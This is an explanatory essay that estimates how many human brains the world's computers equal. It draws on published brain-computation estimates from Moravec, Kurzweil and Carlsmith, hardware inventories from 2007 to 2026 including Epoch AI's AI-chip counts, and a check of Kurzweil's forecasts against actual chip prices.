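# Comparing the world's computing capacity with the computing power of all human brains

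## How is a human brain converted into computing power?

Comparisons between computers and brains rest on one quantity: the number of operations per second that a machine would need in order to do what a human brain does. Researchers have proposed values for it since at least the 1950s. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Stanford and later at Carnegie Mellon University, and Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and author, used theirs to forecast when an affordable machine would match a person. The same quantity allows a larger comparison, between all the world's computers and all its people, by way of two short calculations:

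- brain-equivalents = world computing capacity ÷ brain estimate
- humanity's total = human population × brain estimate

The brain estimate is the number of operations per second needed to match one brain, and a brain-equivalent is any amount of hardware that can perform that many. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to one of his books, Kurzweil multiplied 10^16 calculations per second per brain by ten billion (10^10) brains to get 10^26 calculations per second for the human race.

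The population figure adds little uncertainty. Replacing Kurzweil's round ten billion people with today's roughly eight billion lowers humanity's total computing power by a fifth. But published estimates of one brain's computing power differ by factors of a million or more, and they affect both humanity's total and the number of brains the world's hardware is equivalent to. If the estimate is ten times higher, humanity's total is ten times higher and the hardware is equivalent to a tenth as many brains.

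### The units

Computing power is now usually measured in FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second. A floating-point operation is an addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored in a form like scientific notation. Moravec used MIPS, millions of instructions per second, and Moravec (2003) compared the work done by one instruction to adding two 10-digit numbers. Kurzweil uses cps, calculations per second, interchangeably with instructions per second.

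The three measures are only roughly interchangeable. An instruction may fetch or compare data without doing any arithmetic, and a chip performs many more floating-point operations per second on short numbers than on long ones. The computational neuroscientist Anders Sandberg, in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), objected that a MIPS rating depends heavily on the test program and the processor's design. Moravec answered that the standard test suites usually agree to within a factor of two. Sandberg acknowledged that the problem is smaller when estimates are accurate only to the nearest power of ten, as all the ones below are.

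It is harder to decide what counts as an operation in a brain. In *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain*, the computer scientist Ralph Merkle (1989) thought that neither MIPS nor megaflops quite suited it. He first counted synapse operations, a synapse being the junction where one nerve cell passes a signal to another, and got 10^15 synapses × 10 impulses per second = 10^16. When he instead counted additions of the kind the eye performs and scaled up, he got 10^12 to 10^14. This estimate is lower because an addition takes more work than a synaptic event, so the brain does fewer of them. Merkle settled on 10^13 to 10^16 operations per second. He also made an early comparison with whole populations, suggesting that a future desktop computer performing 10^25 gate operations per second could have the abilities of a billion to a trillion people. Those numbers equal 10^25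 divided by the two ends of his brain range, although switching a single logic gate is a far smaller step than a synapse operation or an addition.

These estimates don't measure how fast people calculate. In *Power rating of natural and artificial thinkers* (1998), Moravec put human general-purpose calculation at under a millionth of a MIPS, or less than one instruction per second. His estimate for the brain, 100 million MIPS, is over 100 trillion times higher because it is the power a general-purpose computer would need to mimic a brain's behaviour, including seeing and walking.

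### Moravec's retina

Moravec started from a piece of nervous tissue whose job engineers had already tried to reproduce. The retina, the thin layer at the back of the eye, sends its output to the brain along about a million fibres, each carrying signals about edges and movement in one small patch of the image. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Moravec compared this output with robot vision programs, which took about 100 instructions to find a single edge or motion in a similar video image. The retina gets through roughly ten images a second, so:

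1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 per second = 10^9 instructions per second = 1,000 MIPS

The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina:

1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS = 10^14 instructions per second

Moravec's estimate works out to 1,000 instructions per second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons. He conceded that this is probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can produce 1,000 finely timed pulses in a second. His estimate assumes very efficient programs that imitate what groups of about a thousand neurons do together.

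Moravec checked the result against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second, and chess programs on ordinary computers used about 16,000 instructions per position. At chess, Deep Blue was therefore equivalent to an ordinary computer running 2 × 10^8 × 16,000 = 3.2 × 10^12 instructions a second, or about 3 million MIPS, which is about a thirtieth of the brain estimate. Moravec thought Kasparov could plausibly apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, which would make the two sides about equal, as they nearly were. The check is weak because the one-thirtieth figure has no independent support. If the retina method had given an estimate ten times higher, an efficiency of one three-hundredth would have seemed almost as plausible.

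By then the figure had already risen twice. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec recalled that in the early 1970s he compared switching in the brain with switching in computer circuits and arrived at about 10^12 operations per second. *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976, revised 1978) contains a version of this argument, based on 40 billion neurons that can each switch between firing and not firing once a millisecond. This gives 40 × 10^9 bits ÷ 10^-3 seconds = 4 × 10^13 bits per second, which Moravec called about a million times the power of the PDP-10, the standard computer in AI laboratories at the time. A PDP-10 ran at a little under 1 MIPS, so a million of them come to roughly 10^12 instructions per second, the number he later recalled.

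In the mid-1980s, for his book *Mind Children*, Moravec switched to basing his estimate on the retina, scaled it up by the number of neurons and got 10^13 for the brain. For *Robot*, in the late 1990s, he scaled by volume, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and got 10^14. He used 10^9 for the retina both times, so the tenfold increase came entirely from his choice of multiplier.

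Sandberg objected that the retina and the brain differ too much in structure to be compared by volume. The brain has 10^11 to 10^12 neurons and the retina 10^8, a ratio of only 1,000 to 10,000. He concluded that Moravec's figure of 10^14 instructions per second might be one or two powers of ten too small, but multiplying the retina's 10^9 by this ratio gives a lower figure, 10^12 to 10^13. Sandberg's separate estimate was higher than Moravec's. He grouped the cells of the cortex into about 10^8 columns of about 100 neurons and linked each column to 1% of the others, which makes 10^14 links. At 100 spikes per second on each link, this gives 10^16 events per second, a hundred times Moravec's total if each event takes one instruction.

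Moravec replied that evolution can as easily make one large neuron as two half its size, using the same amount of material and energy, so computation should scale with volume. He also rejected counting switching events, because the final computation matters, not "the fuss in doing it". He was less certain about the retina. It has to be thin enough to be transparent, so evolution may have packed more computation into it than into ordinary brain tissue, which would make the 10^14 estimate too high, or the constraint may have limited its computation, which would make the estimate too low.

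### Kurzweil's two figures

Kurzweil, in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), adopted Moravec's method and added two more estimates of the same type. All three take a region whose function some program already reproduces and scale up:

- For the retina he used weight. The brain is about 75,000 times heavier than the 0.02 grams of image-processing neurons, and 10^9 × 75,000 = 7.5 × 10^13, or about 10^14 instructions per second.
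- For hearing he relied on the work of Lloyd Watts, who estimated that locating sounds as well as a person does takes 10^11 cps. The regions responsible hold at least 0.1% of the brain's neurons, so 10^11 × 1,000 = 10^14 cps.
- For the cerebellum he cited a simulation at the University of Texas that spent 10^8 cps on 10^4 neurons. That is 10^4 cps per neuron, and 10^4 × 10^11 neurons = 10^15 cps.

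Kurzweil took the agreement between the three rough estimates as support for the approach. He then raised the result to 10^16 cps because the reverse engineering of the brain was at an early stage. The figure he used in his forecasts therefore includes an added safety margin and does not come directly from any calculation.

His other figure, 10^19 cps, is for a different undertaking. Kurzweil thought 10^16 enough to re-create human pattern recognition, intellect and emotional intelligence. To copy a particular person's knowledge, skills and personality, he thought a machine might have to simulate the parts of individual neurons, with all their nonlinear interactions. The appendix multiplies it out:

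10^11 neurons × 10^3 connections per neuron × 10^2 transactions per second × 10^3 calculations per transaction = 10^19 cps

With this figure, humanity's total becomes 10^10 × 10^19 = 10^29 cps, a thousand times the 10^26 cps he used to predict when machines would overtake the human race.

### Carlsmith's four methods

The most thorough review is Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), which he wrote for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy after consulting more than 30 experts. Carlsmith estimated how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer with the right software to perform any cognitive task that a brain can. He judged success only by inputs and outputs, so factors such as consciousness did not count.

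Carlsmith put most weight on what he called the mechanistic method, which adds up the computation needed to model the brain's machinery in as much detail as its performance requires. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses. He assumed that the average neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times a second, so synapses receive 10^13 to 10^15 spikes every second. Allowing 1 to 100 FLOP for the effect of each spike gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Modelling whether a neuron fires takes another 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron, which also comes to 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s over 10^11 neurons. He judged that learning plausibly fits within the same range, and that the brain's other forms of signalling, such as those through slower chemicals or electric fields, add comparatively little.

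Carlsmith differs from earlier authors on several points, including the firing rate, which many of them assumed to be much higher. Replacing the 10^2 transactions per second in Kurzweil's multiplication with Carlsmith's 0.1 to 1 per second lowers the result from 10^19 to between 10^16 and 10^17.

Moravec and Kurzweil used the functional method, and Carlsmith's treatment shows how widely its results can vary. The brain is 10^3 to 10^6 times the retina, depending on whether one scales by mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy, so Moravec's 10^9 for the retina could imply 10^12 to 10^15 for the brain. The retina also does more than detect edges and motion; for example, it can anticipate movement and adapt to changes in light. Estimates based on artificial neural networks that predict the retina's output are 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s for the retina and 10^16 to 10^20 for the brain.

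Carlsmith also made an estimate from the visual cortex. In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), his summary of the work, he started with an image classifier that needs 10^9 FLOP per picture. At ten pictures a second, about the rate at which people recognise images, it would need 10^10 FLOP/s. He multiplied this by 100 to allow for the classifier's shortcomings and assumed that the task occupies 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain, which gives 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s for the whole brain. He called the multiplier and the share of the brain "very made-up".

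Physics suggests an upper limit on the computing power needed to match a brain. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, about 3 × 10^-21 joules at body temperature. The brain runs on about 20 watts, enough for 20 ÷ (3 × 10^-21), or about 7 × 10^21, erasures per second. If every FLOP erased one bit, an ideal computer with the brain's energy supply could do at most 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s, or about 10^21 if each FLOP erased eight bits. The limit is not strict, because a brain need not use operations that erase bits as a computer's do, but Carlsmith thought it unlikely that the true requirement is higher. His remaining method, which he did not examine in detail, infers computation from the brain's capacity to move signals around, and one such estimate gives 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

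Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough, and he gave less than a 10% chance to a requirement above 10^21. He warned that the experts willing to talk to him may have leaned towards low figures. Much of their disagreement was about the burden of proof. Some took simple neuron models as the default and wanted evidence that more detail matters, while others started from the full biochemistry and wanted evidence that any of it can be left out. Experiments could not settle the matter in 2020. Biologists had had a wiring diagram of the 302 neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans* since 1986, but nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of conditions.

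Carlsmith's 10^15 is an estimate of how much computing power is sufficient to do a brain's work, not a minimum or, strictly, an "equivalent". He compares the problem to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows how many bricks are enough for a bridge but not whether a better design would use fewer. If 10^15 is enough, dividing the world's computing capacity by it gives a lower bound on the number of brains whose work that hardware could do with the best possible software.

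### Why the published figures lie so far apart

AI Impacts, a research group that collects evidence about the future of AI, has gathered many authors' estimates of the brain's computing power. Its article *Global computing capacity*, which covers the world's hardware at the end of 2015 and is now marked as out of date, gives a range of 3 × 10^13 to 10^25 FLOP/s, with a median of 10^18. The group's *Costs of human-level hardware* gives the same range, with the lower end written as 10^13.5. Its *Brain performance in FLOPS* gives a wider range of 10^12 to 10^28 and notes that some of the estimates do not look credible even at first glance.

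The median is the middle item in a list of published numbers, so it would move if someone added ten more papers of one kind. The papers also estimate different things. The high estimates come from Anders Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in 2008 estimated the computing power needed to emulate a brain, that is, to copy its mechanism closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. They arrived at 10^18 FLOP/s for a network of simplified spiking neurons, 10^22 for a model of the cells' electrical behaviour and 10^25 for a model of their metabolism. At the low end, the engineer Eric Drexler compared AI programs with the brain functions they resemble and concluded in 2019 that 10^15 FLOP/s exceeds the brain's basic functional capacity. Drexler and the emulators could both be right, since a machine may match what a brain does without copying how the brain does it. The physical limits instead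 give the maximum amount of ordinary computation that the brain's energy could power.

The answer can also depend on the hardware. *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, estimates about 10^14 FLOP/s, roughly what a single gaming graphics card can do. A reader objected that such cards reach their top speed only on dense grids of numbers, whereas the brain's wiring is sparse. Padding out the brain's 10^14 synapses with zeros would make 10^15 values, and updating those 100 times a second would take 10^17 FLOP/s.

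Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer that cost about $1 billion, performs about 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s, according to Carlsmith. Assuming that one instruction, one calculation and one FLOP are equivalent, the table shows Fugaku's speed divided by each brain estimate, and each estimate multiplied by eight billion people.

| Brain estimate | Operations per second | What the machine has to do | Fugaku in brain-equivalents | Humanity's total |
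|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 | Match overall behaviour, with very efficient programs | 4,000 | 8 × 10^23 |
| Carlsmith, 2020 | 10^15 | Perform any cognitive task a brain can | 400 | 8 × 10^24 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10^16 | Simulate the function of every brain region | 40 | 8 × 10^25 |
| AI Impacts' median | 10^18 | No single task; the middle of a mixed list | 0.4 | 8 × 10^27 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10^19 | Simulate every neuron and connection | 0.04 | 8 × 10^28 |
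| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | 10^25 | Emulate the metabolism of the cells | 0.00000004 | 8 × 10^34 |

Estimates of the computing power needed to match the brain's performance are the right ones for comparing what machines and people can get done. This makes Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17 the central estimate, though its ends still differ by a factor of 10,000. Most figures of 10^18 and above are estimates of what it would take to copy a brain in detail.

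## How many human brains do the world's computers amount to?

Nobody can count the world's computers directly, so researchers have added up devices by type, extended old growth rates, divided spending by prices and, most recently, tracked sales of AI chips. Their totals range from about 2 × 10^20 instructions per second in 2007 to about 8 × 10^22 eight-bit operations per second in autumn 2026. At Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 operations per second for one brain, these totals equal 200,000 brains and 80 million brains, the latter being 1% of humanity. The two totals cover almost entirely different machines and are in different units.

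### The inventory of 2007

Later estimates build on Hilbert and López's *The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information* (*Science*, 2011). For each type of device, they multiplied the number installed by its performance, allowing for older, slower machines that were still installed. The whole study drew on 1,120 sources and covered 1986 to 2007.

Hilbert and López divided computers into two groups. One group, general-purpose computers, consists of machines whose users direct what they do: personal computers, games consoles, mobile phones, servers and mainframes, supercomputers and pocket calculators. In 2007 these could carry out 6.4 × 10^18 instructions per second. Personal computers supplied about two-thirds of this, games consoles a quarter, and supercomputers well under 1%. In 1986 pocket calculators had supplied the largest share, 41%.

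The other group consists of chips that do a fixed job inside some other device. Hilbert and López sampled three kinds: signal processors, the microcontrollers that run appliances, and graphics chips. The sample came to 1.9 × 10^20 instructions per second, with graphics chips accounting for 97%. They called this the least complete part of their inventory and meant it mainly to show that specialised chips outweigh general-purpose ones. Together the two groups give:

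6.4 × 10^18 + 1.9 × 10^20 ≈ 2 × 10^20 instructions per second

For the brain they counted nerve impulses:

10^11 neurons × 10^3 connections per neuron × 10^3 impulses per second = 10^17 impulses per second

Hilbert's website compares the world's computers in 2007 with the nerve impulses of 64 people (6.4 × 10^18 ÷ 10^17 = 64), and says that in 1999 they matched a single brain. The website applies the figure of 64 to all computing devices, but the figure covers only general-purpose ones. Including specialised chips gives 2 × 10^20 ÷ 10^17 = 2,000 brains.

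Both numbers are low because they assume that neurons fire 1,000 times per second, the most they can manage. With Carlsmith's average of 0.1 to 1, the same multiplication gives 10^13 to 10^14 impulses per second, and the general-purpose computers of 2007 equal 64,000 to 640,000 brains. The figure for computers is also a maximum, since it assumes that every machine runs at full speed. Hilbert and López estimated effective use at 5.8% to 9.1% of installed capacity, based on the time people spent at their computers.

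They were less sure of their computing figures than of those for storage and communication. Computation has no accepted unit comparable to the bit for information, so they used instructions per second, the measure available in existing statistics. They also did not account for improvements in software, which let the same machine do more.

Computing capacity grew so fast between 1986 and 2007 that these doubts matter little to the trend. AI Impacts quotes combined totals from a companion paper of 2012 of 7.3 × 10^14 instructions per second in 1986, 2.25 × 10^16 in 1993, 1.8 × 10^18 in 2000 and 1.96 × 10^20 in 2007. At 10^15 instructions per second per brain, the world's computers amounted to less than one brain in 1986, 22 in 1993, 1,800 in 2000 and 196,000 in 2007.

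### Naik's extrapolation

In February 2014 Vipul Naik compiled research notes on the world's computing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI. Naik guessed that the world's computers were performing 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP/s and could perform 10^22 to 10^24 if all ran at full capacity, although the energy costs would make that unsustainable. At 10^15 FLOP/s per brain, full capacity would have equaled 10 million to a billion brains.

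The lower end follows from the growth Hilbert and López had observed. Specialised chips, which made up nearly all the capacity, had been doubling every 14 months. Seven years hold six such doublings:

2 × 10^20 × 2^6 ≈ 1.3 × 10^22 instructions per second

The upper end is a hundred times higher and harder to defend. Naik took the 2007 figure of 6.4 × 10^18 to be the amount of computing people's machines actually did, and assumed their capacity was far larger. But Hilbert and López had already measured capacity, so scaling up their figure to allow for idle machines counts their unused capacity twice.

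AI Impacts thought even the lower end far too high, because the world could not have paid for it. The cheapest hardware it knew of in 2015 was the graphics chip, at about $3 per GFLOP/s (a billion FLOP/s). If hardware lasts three years, that is $1 per GFLOP/s per year:

- 10^22 FLOP/s = 10^13 GFLOP/s, which costs $10^13 a year
- world output was about $8 × 10^13 a year
- 10^13 ÷ (8 × 10^13) ≈ 13%

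Hardware providing 10^24 FLOP/s would cost about 1,300% of world output, which rules out the upper end of Naik's range. The lower end is implausible but not ruled out. The calculation understates the cost, however, because it uses the price of the cheapest graphics chips, and phones and laptops cost more per FLOP/s. The highest figure AI Impacts allowed for actual spending on hardware, $1.5 trillion, was under 2% of world output.

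### Spending divided by price

AI Impacts then used the same prices to make an estimate of its own. Market researchers disagreed widely about how much the world spent on hardware, partly because they did not all include the same products, so it took a range of $300 billion to $1,500 billion for 2015. At $3 per GFLOP/s:

- bought in 2015: 10^20 to 5 × 10^20 FLOP/s
- in use, counting three years of purchases: 3 × 10^20 to 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP/s

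AI Impacts suspected that this estimate was somewhat high, because sales had probably been growing, so the two earlier years would have added less than 2015 did, and because not everyone buys the cheapest hardware. Allowing for an error of up to a factor of four lowered the bottom of the range to 7.5 × 10^19 FLOP/s. But Hilbert and López had estimated 2 × 10^20 for 2007, and the world's computing power was unlikely to have shrunk since then. AI Impacts therefore used their figure as the lower end of its final estimate for the end of 2015, which was 2 × 10^20 to 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP/s.

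This implies that capacity had grown by between 0% and 25% a year since 2007. In the two decades before, according to Hilbert and López, general-purpose computing had grown by 61% a year and specialised computing by 86%. AI Impacts was surprised by the sharp slowdown. It suggested that prices might have been falling more slowly, that people might have cut their spending, or that the 2007 inventory might have been too high. It has since warned that the page may have been wrong even for 2015.

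At the median brain estimate, 10^18 FLOP/s, the world's hardware at the end of 2015 equalled 200 to 1,500 brains. The most favourable combination sets the most hardware against the smallest brain:

1.5 × 10^21 ÷ (3 × 10^13) = 5 × 10^7, or 50 million brains

That was a little under 1% of the world's population. If a brain needs 10^25 FLOP/s, the largest estimate, all the computers on Earth together could not have run a single one.

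Katja Grace (2016) projected these figures fifty years ahead in *What if you turned the world's hardware into AI minds?*, a post on the AI Impacts blog. Grace usually assumed growth of 25% a year, which over fifty years multiplies the hardware by 1.25^50, or about 70,000, and turns 1,500 brains into roughly 100 million. This fits Grace's remark that the most plausible lines on the graph do not reach the world's population within the period. Grace also considered growth of 86% a year, the fastest Grace knew of for related hardware. At that rate 1,500 brains become eight billion in about 25 years, but Grace did not think such growth could plausibly last.

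The graph's caption swaps its hardware labels, calling 2 × 10^20 FLOP/s "high" and 1.5 × 10^21 "low". This matters because Grace picked out the line with a median brain and "high" hardware as probably the most plausible. With the labels as printed, that line starts at 200 brains, but Grace more likely meant the one that starts at 1,500.

### Epoch AI's count of AI chips

The best recent figures cover only the specialised chips that data centres use to train and run AI models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates how many of these chips the main designers have sold since 2022. Its database includes chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei and Cambricon.

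Most of these companies do not publish how many chips they sell. For Nvidia, the largest, Epoch AI takes the company's reported quarterly revenue, splits it among the different chips using what executives have told investors, and divides each chip's share by an average price for that chip. Google buys its chips through Broadcom, so Epoch uses Broadcom's revenue and an estimate of what the chips cost to make. For Huawei, it relies on outside analysts.

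Sales figures from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, offer a check on the largest part of the count. He put sales outside China up to October 2025 at 4 million chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million of its successor, Blackwell. Epoch's model gives 4.3 million Hopper chips and 2.54 million Blackwell chips. Its Blackwell figure is about 15% below Huang's, a small difference compared with the disagreements over the brain's computing power.

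Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* adds up chips of different speeds by converting them into H100-equivalents. It divides each chip's peak eight-bit operations per second by the H100's. One of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3 H100s. The H20, which Nvidia slowed down to comply with American export rules, counts as about 0.15. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations per second, or about 2 × 10^15, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*.

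Epoch's first count, which it published in January 2026 in *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, came to more than 15 million H100-equivalents. By May, in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), it put sales up to the end of 2025 at about 20 million:

20 × 10^6 × 1.979 × 10^15 ≈ 4 × 10^22 operations per second

The number of physical chips sold by then was also roughly 20 million, but this is a coincidence, because many of them were slower than an H100 and many were faster.

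The stock has grown quickly since. Epoch's later findings allow three rough calculations of its size in 2026:

- Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reported Epoch's finding that the 60 or so largest sites, as of July, had a capacity of 12 million H100-equivalents, about 27% of the AI computing power deployed worldwide. 12 million ÷ 0.27 ≈ 44 million. Some of those sites were still under construction, so this may be too high.
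- Jason Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (2026), found that eight-bit computing capacity had grown 2.6 times in a year. Buyers had taken about 16 million H100-equivalents by the third quarter of 2025, and 16 million × 2.6 ≈ 42 million.
- About 4 million H100-equivalents were sold in the last quarter of 2025, and Epoch AI finds that quarterly additions have been growing about 2.5 times a year. At that pace the next three quarters add 5.0 + 6.3 + 7.9 ≈ 19 million, which makes 39 million by the end of September 2026.

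All three use Epoch's data, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. They suggest a stock of about 40 million H100-equivalents in autumn 2026, or 8 × 10^22 operations per second.

### The stock in brains

The table shows the computing stock at the end of 2025 and in autumn 2026, divided by each of five estimates of a human brain's computing power, and compares the results with a population of eight billion.

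| Brain estimate (operations per second) | Brains, end of 2025 | Share of humanity | Brains, autumn 2026 | Share of humanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 (Moravec) | 400 million | 5% | 800 million | 10% |
| 10^15 (Carlsmith) | 40 million | 0.5% | 80 million | 1% |
| 10^16 (Kurzweil) | 4 million | 0.05% | 8 million | 0.1% |
| 10^18 (AI Impacts' median) | 40,000 | 0.0005% | 80,000 | 0.001% |
| 10^25 (Sandberg and Bostrom) | 0.004 | 5 × 10^-11 % | 0.008 | 10^-10 % |

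Chip sales doubled every figure in less than a year, but the figures differ far more from row to row. Even within Carlsmith's central range, the autumn 2026 stock equals eight billion brains, one for every person alive, if a brain is put at 10^13, and 800,000 if it is put at 10^17.

AI chips alone now exceed 10^22 FLOP/s, the figure that AI Impacts judged unaffordable for all the world's computers in 2014. This capacity became affordable because computation became much cheaper. At Huang's average price of $25,000, a Hopper chip costs about 1.3 cents per GFLOP/s, compared with $3 in 2015. Part of this roughly 240-fold fall comes from counting simpler operations. Spending has also risen, and Epoch expected investment in AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, or almost 1% of world output.

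### Idle chips, missing devices and eight-bit numbers

Epoch counts chips delivered by their makers, but data centres need time to install them. If installation takes three months, about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents delivered by the end of 2025 were running at that point; if it takes six months, about 12 million were. At 10^15 operations per second per brain, this lowers the estimate from 40 million brains to 32 million or 24 million. Epoch does not subtract retired chips, but the effect is small because most of the stock is less than two years old. Its estimates for individual chips are typically uncertain by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction.

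The count also leaves out personal computers, phones, games consoles, gaming graphics cards, the chips in self-driving cars, and the AI chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves. Consumer devices supplied nearly all the capacity that Hilbert and López found in 2007, but how much they would add today is uncertain. If AI Impacts' range for 2015 had grown by 25% a year, it would have reached 1.9 × 10^21 to 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP/s by 2025, which is 5% to 35% of the AI chips' total. The total would be lower if growth was slower, since 25% was the top of a range that began at zero, and far higher if growth matched the rates of the 1990s.

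The change of unit, by contrast, makes recent totals look larger relative to the old ones. An eight-bit number can take only 256 values, while the 10-digit numbers in Moravec's description of an instruction need 34 bits. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* gives a rough rule that halving the number of bits doubles a chip's speed. Counting 32-bit operations instead of eight-bit ones would therefore cut the capacity of the autumn 2026 stock to about a quarter, or 2 × 10^22 operations per second. By Moravec's brain estimate, that equals 200 million brains instead of the 800 million in the table.

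Peak speed is also an imperfect measure of how much work a chip does. A chip running an AI model spends much of its time moving data to and from memory and exchanging it with other chips. Li compared chips using an index that accounts for this and found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the same year that eight-bit capacity grew 2.6-fold. A count of brains based on peak operations reflects only the smaller increase.

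## When will the world's computers exceed all human brains?

In 2005 Kurzweil predicted that the world's computers would exceed all human brains in the early 2030s. The price of computing has since fallen much more slowly than he forecast, but spending on it has risen faster, and the world's stock of AI chips is now growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that pace held, the stock would match eight billion brains in 2029 using Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power, in late 2031 using Carlsmith's and in 2034 using Kurzweil's. The later dates are doubtful because spending on AI is already almost 1% of world output and would have to nearly double every year to sustain that growth.

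### Kurzweil's argument

Merkle gave no date for his desktop computer with the abilities of a billion or more people, saying only that it would need mature nanotechnology, and software able to use it. Kurzweil supplied dates by projecting prices and spending forward. His argument in *The Singularity Is Near* has four steps:

1. The human race has a capacity of 10^26 cps.
2. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy about 10^17 cps.
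3. The world spent more than $10^11 on computation in 2005 and will spend $10^12 a year by 2030. That is 10^9 lots of $1,000, so a year's new hardware will provide 10^9 × 10^17 = 10^26 cps, as much as all living people.
4. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10^26 cps. A year's new hardware will then provide 10^9 × 10^26 = 10^35 cps, a billion times the capacity of the human race.

For the early 2030s, the book gives a range of 10^26 to 10^29 cps a year. The upper end assumes that specialised chips and idle computers on the internet raise what $1,000 buys to 10^20 cps. Kurzweil also expected machines to get more out of the same capacity than people do, since they can always run at their peak and can share memories and skills. Even so, he did not think that matching humanity would be enough for the Singularity, his name for "a profound and disruptive transformation in human capability". He set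 its date at 2045, when he expected the yearly output to be a billion times humanity's capacity.

The book's appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, gives a formula for prices, which Kurzweil fitted to twentieth-century machines:

cps per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

For 1900 the exponent is 6 − 11 = −5, which means one calculation every 100,000 seconds, or roughly one a day. For 2000 it is 20.4 − 11 = 9.4, or about 2.5 billion calculations a second. The exponent itself grows exponentially, so the annual growth in the computing power $1,000 buys rises from about 1.8-fold in 2005 to 2.7-fold in 2045. According to the appendix, $1,000 buys the computing power of one human brain in about 2023, the same power costs one cent by about 2037, and $1,000 buys the computing power of all human brains in about 2049.

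These dates conflict with the main text. For 2045 the formula gives:

6 × 3.4^1.45 − 11 ≈ 24.4

Under the appendix's formula, $1,000 would buy 10^24.4 cps in 2045, about 40 times less than the 10^26 in step 4. A year's output would then be about 25 million times humanity's capacity instead of a billion times, and would reach a billion times in about 2049. The formula is more optimistic than the main text for earlier years, giving 10^17 cps for $1,000 in about 2026 instead of the early 2030s. Elsewhere in the same chapter, Kurzweil writes that $1,000 of computing will exceed the capacity of all human brains by 2050, which agrees with the appendix. The price he used to choose 2045 is therefore more optimistic than his other projections for the same period.

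AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs the argument and questions the billionfold threshold. AI Impacts found it unclear why producing enough hardware each year to match all human brains would not be disruptive, or why producing a billion times as much would be. It thought the threshold might make sense as an upper limit, by which point something disruptive should already have happened. It also objected that machines can have some advantages over people, such as accuracy, without being better overall.

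The date depends heavily on the threshold. With the appendix's prices and spending of $10^12 a year, annual output equals humanity's capacity in about 2026, a million times that in 2042, a billion times in 2049 and a trillion times in 2055. Kurzweil has not kept to one multiple. Earlier in the 2005 chapter, he describes the Singularity as an expansion of human intelligence by a factor of trillions. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he kept the dates of 2045 for the Singularity and 2029 for human-level AI, but wrote of people extending their minds many millions of times over. That multiple applies to each person's mind rather than to a year's hardware, so the two are not directly comparable. Neither book's multiple explains why the date should be 2045.

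### How the forecasts have fared

Prices are the easiest part to check. The H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023, cost about $25,000, so in the year when $1,000 was supposed to buy 10^16 cps it bought:

1.979 × 10^15 ÷ 25 ≈ 7.9 × 10^13 eight-bit operations per second

That is about 127 times less than the forecast. Epoch AI's estimates of units and prices imply that in the third quarter of 2025 buyers paid about $51 billion for 3.9 million H100-equivalents, or $13,100 each. For $1,000 they got 1.979 × 10^15 ÷ 13.1 ≈ 1.5 × 10^14 operations per second. Kurzweil's formula gives 5 × 10^16 for 2025, so the gap had widened to about 330 times.

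The comparison favours Kurzweil because it counts simple eight-bit operations and leaves out the cost of servers and buildings, which Epoch AI notes adds substantially to the cost of the chips. It also uses AI chips, which are specialised hardware, and he expected such hardware to provide a thousand times more computing for the money than his main trend.

His later figures also fall short of the formula. According to Kurzweil, a dollar in 2024 bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as in 2005, after inflation, and the amount doubled about every 16 months. The formula predicts a rise from 10^10.69 to 10^16.03 cps per $1,000 between 2005 and 2023, a factor of about 220,000. Kurzweil nevertheless concluded that progress towards the Singularity was on schedule.

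Kurzweil's forecast of when $1,000 would buy the computing power of a human brain would have been very close if he had kept the lower estimate of 10^14 cps, which two of his calculations for brain regions gave. By that estimate, $1,000 would have bought 0.8 of a brain in 2023 and 1.5 brains in 2025.

He was too cautious about spending. Spending on AI chips and data centres alone is already approaching $1 trillion a year, four years before Kurzweil expected all computing to cost that much. (His appendix, oddly, puts the resources available for computation at about a trillion dollars a year already in 2005, ten times the figure in the main text.)

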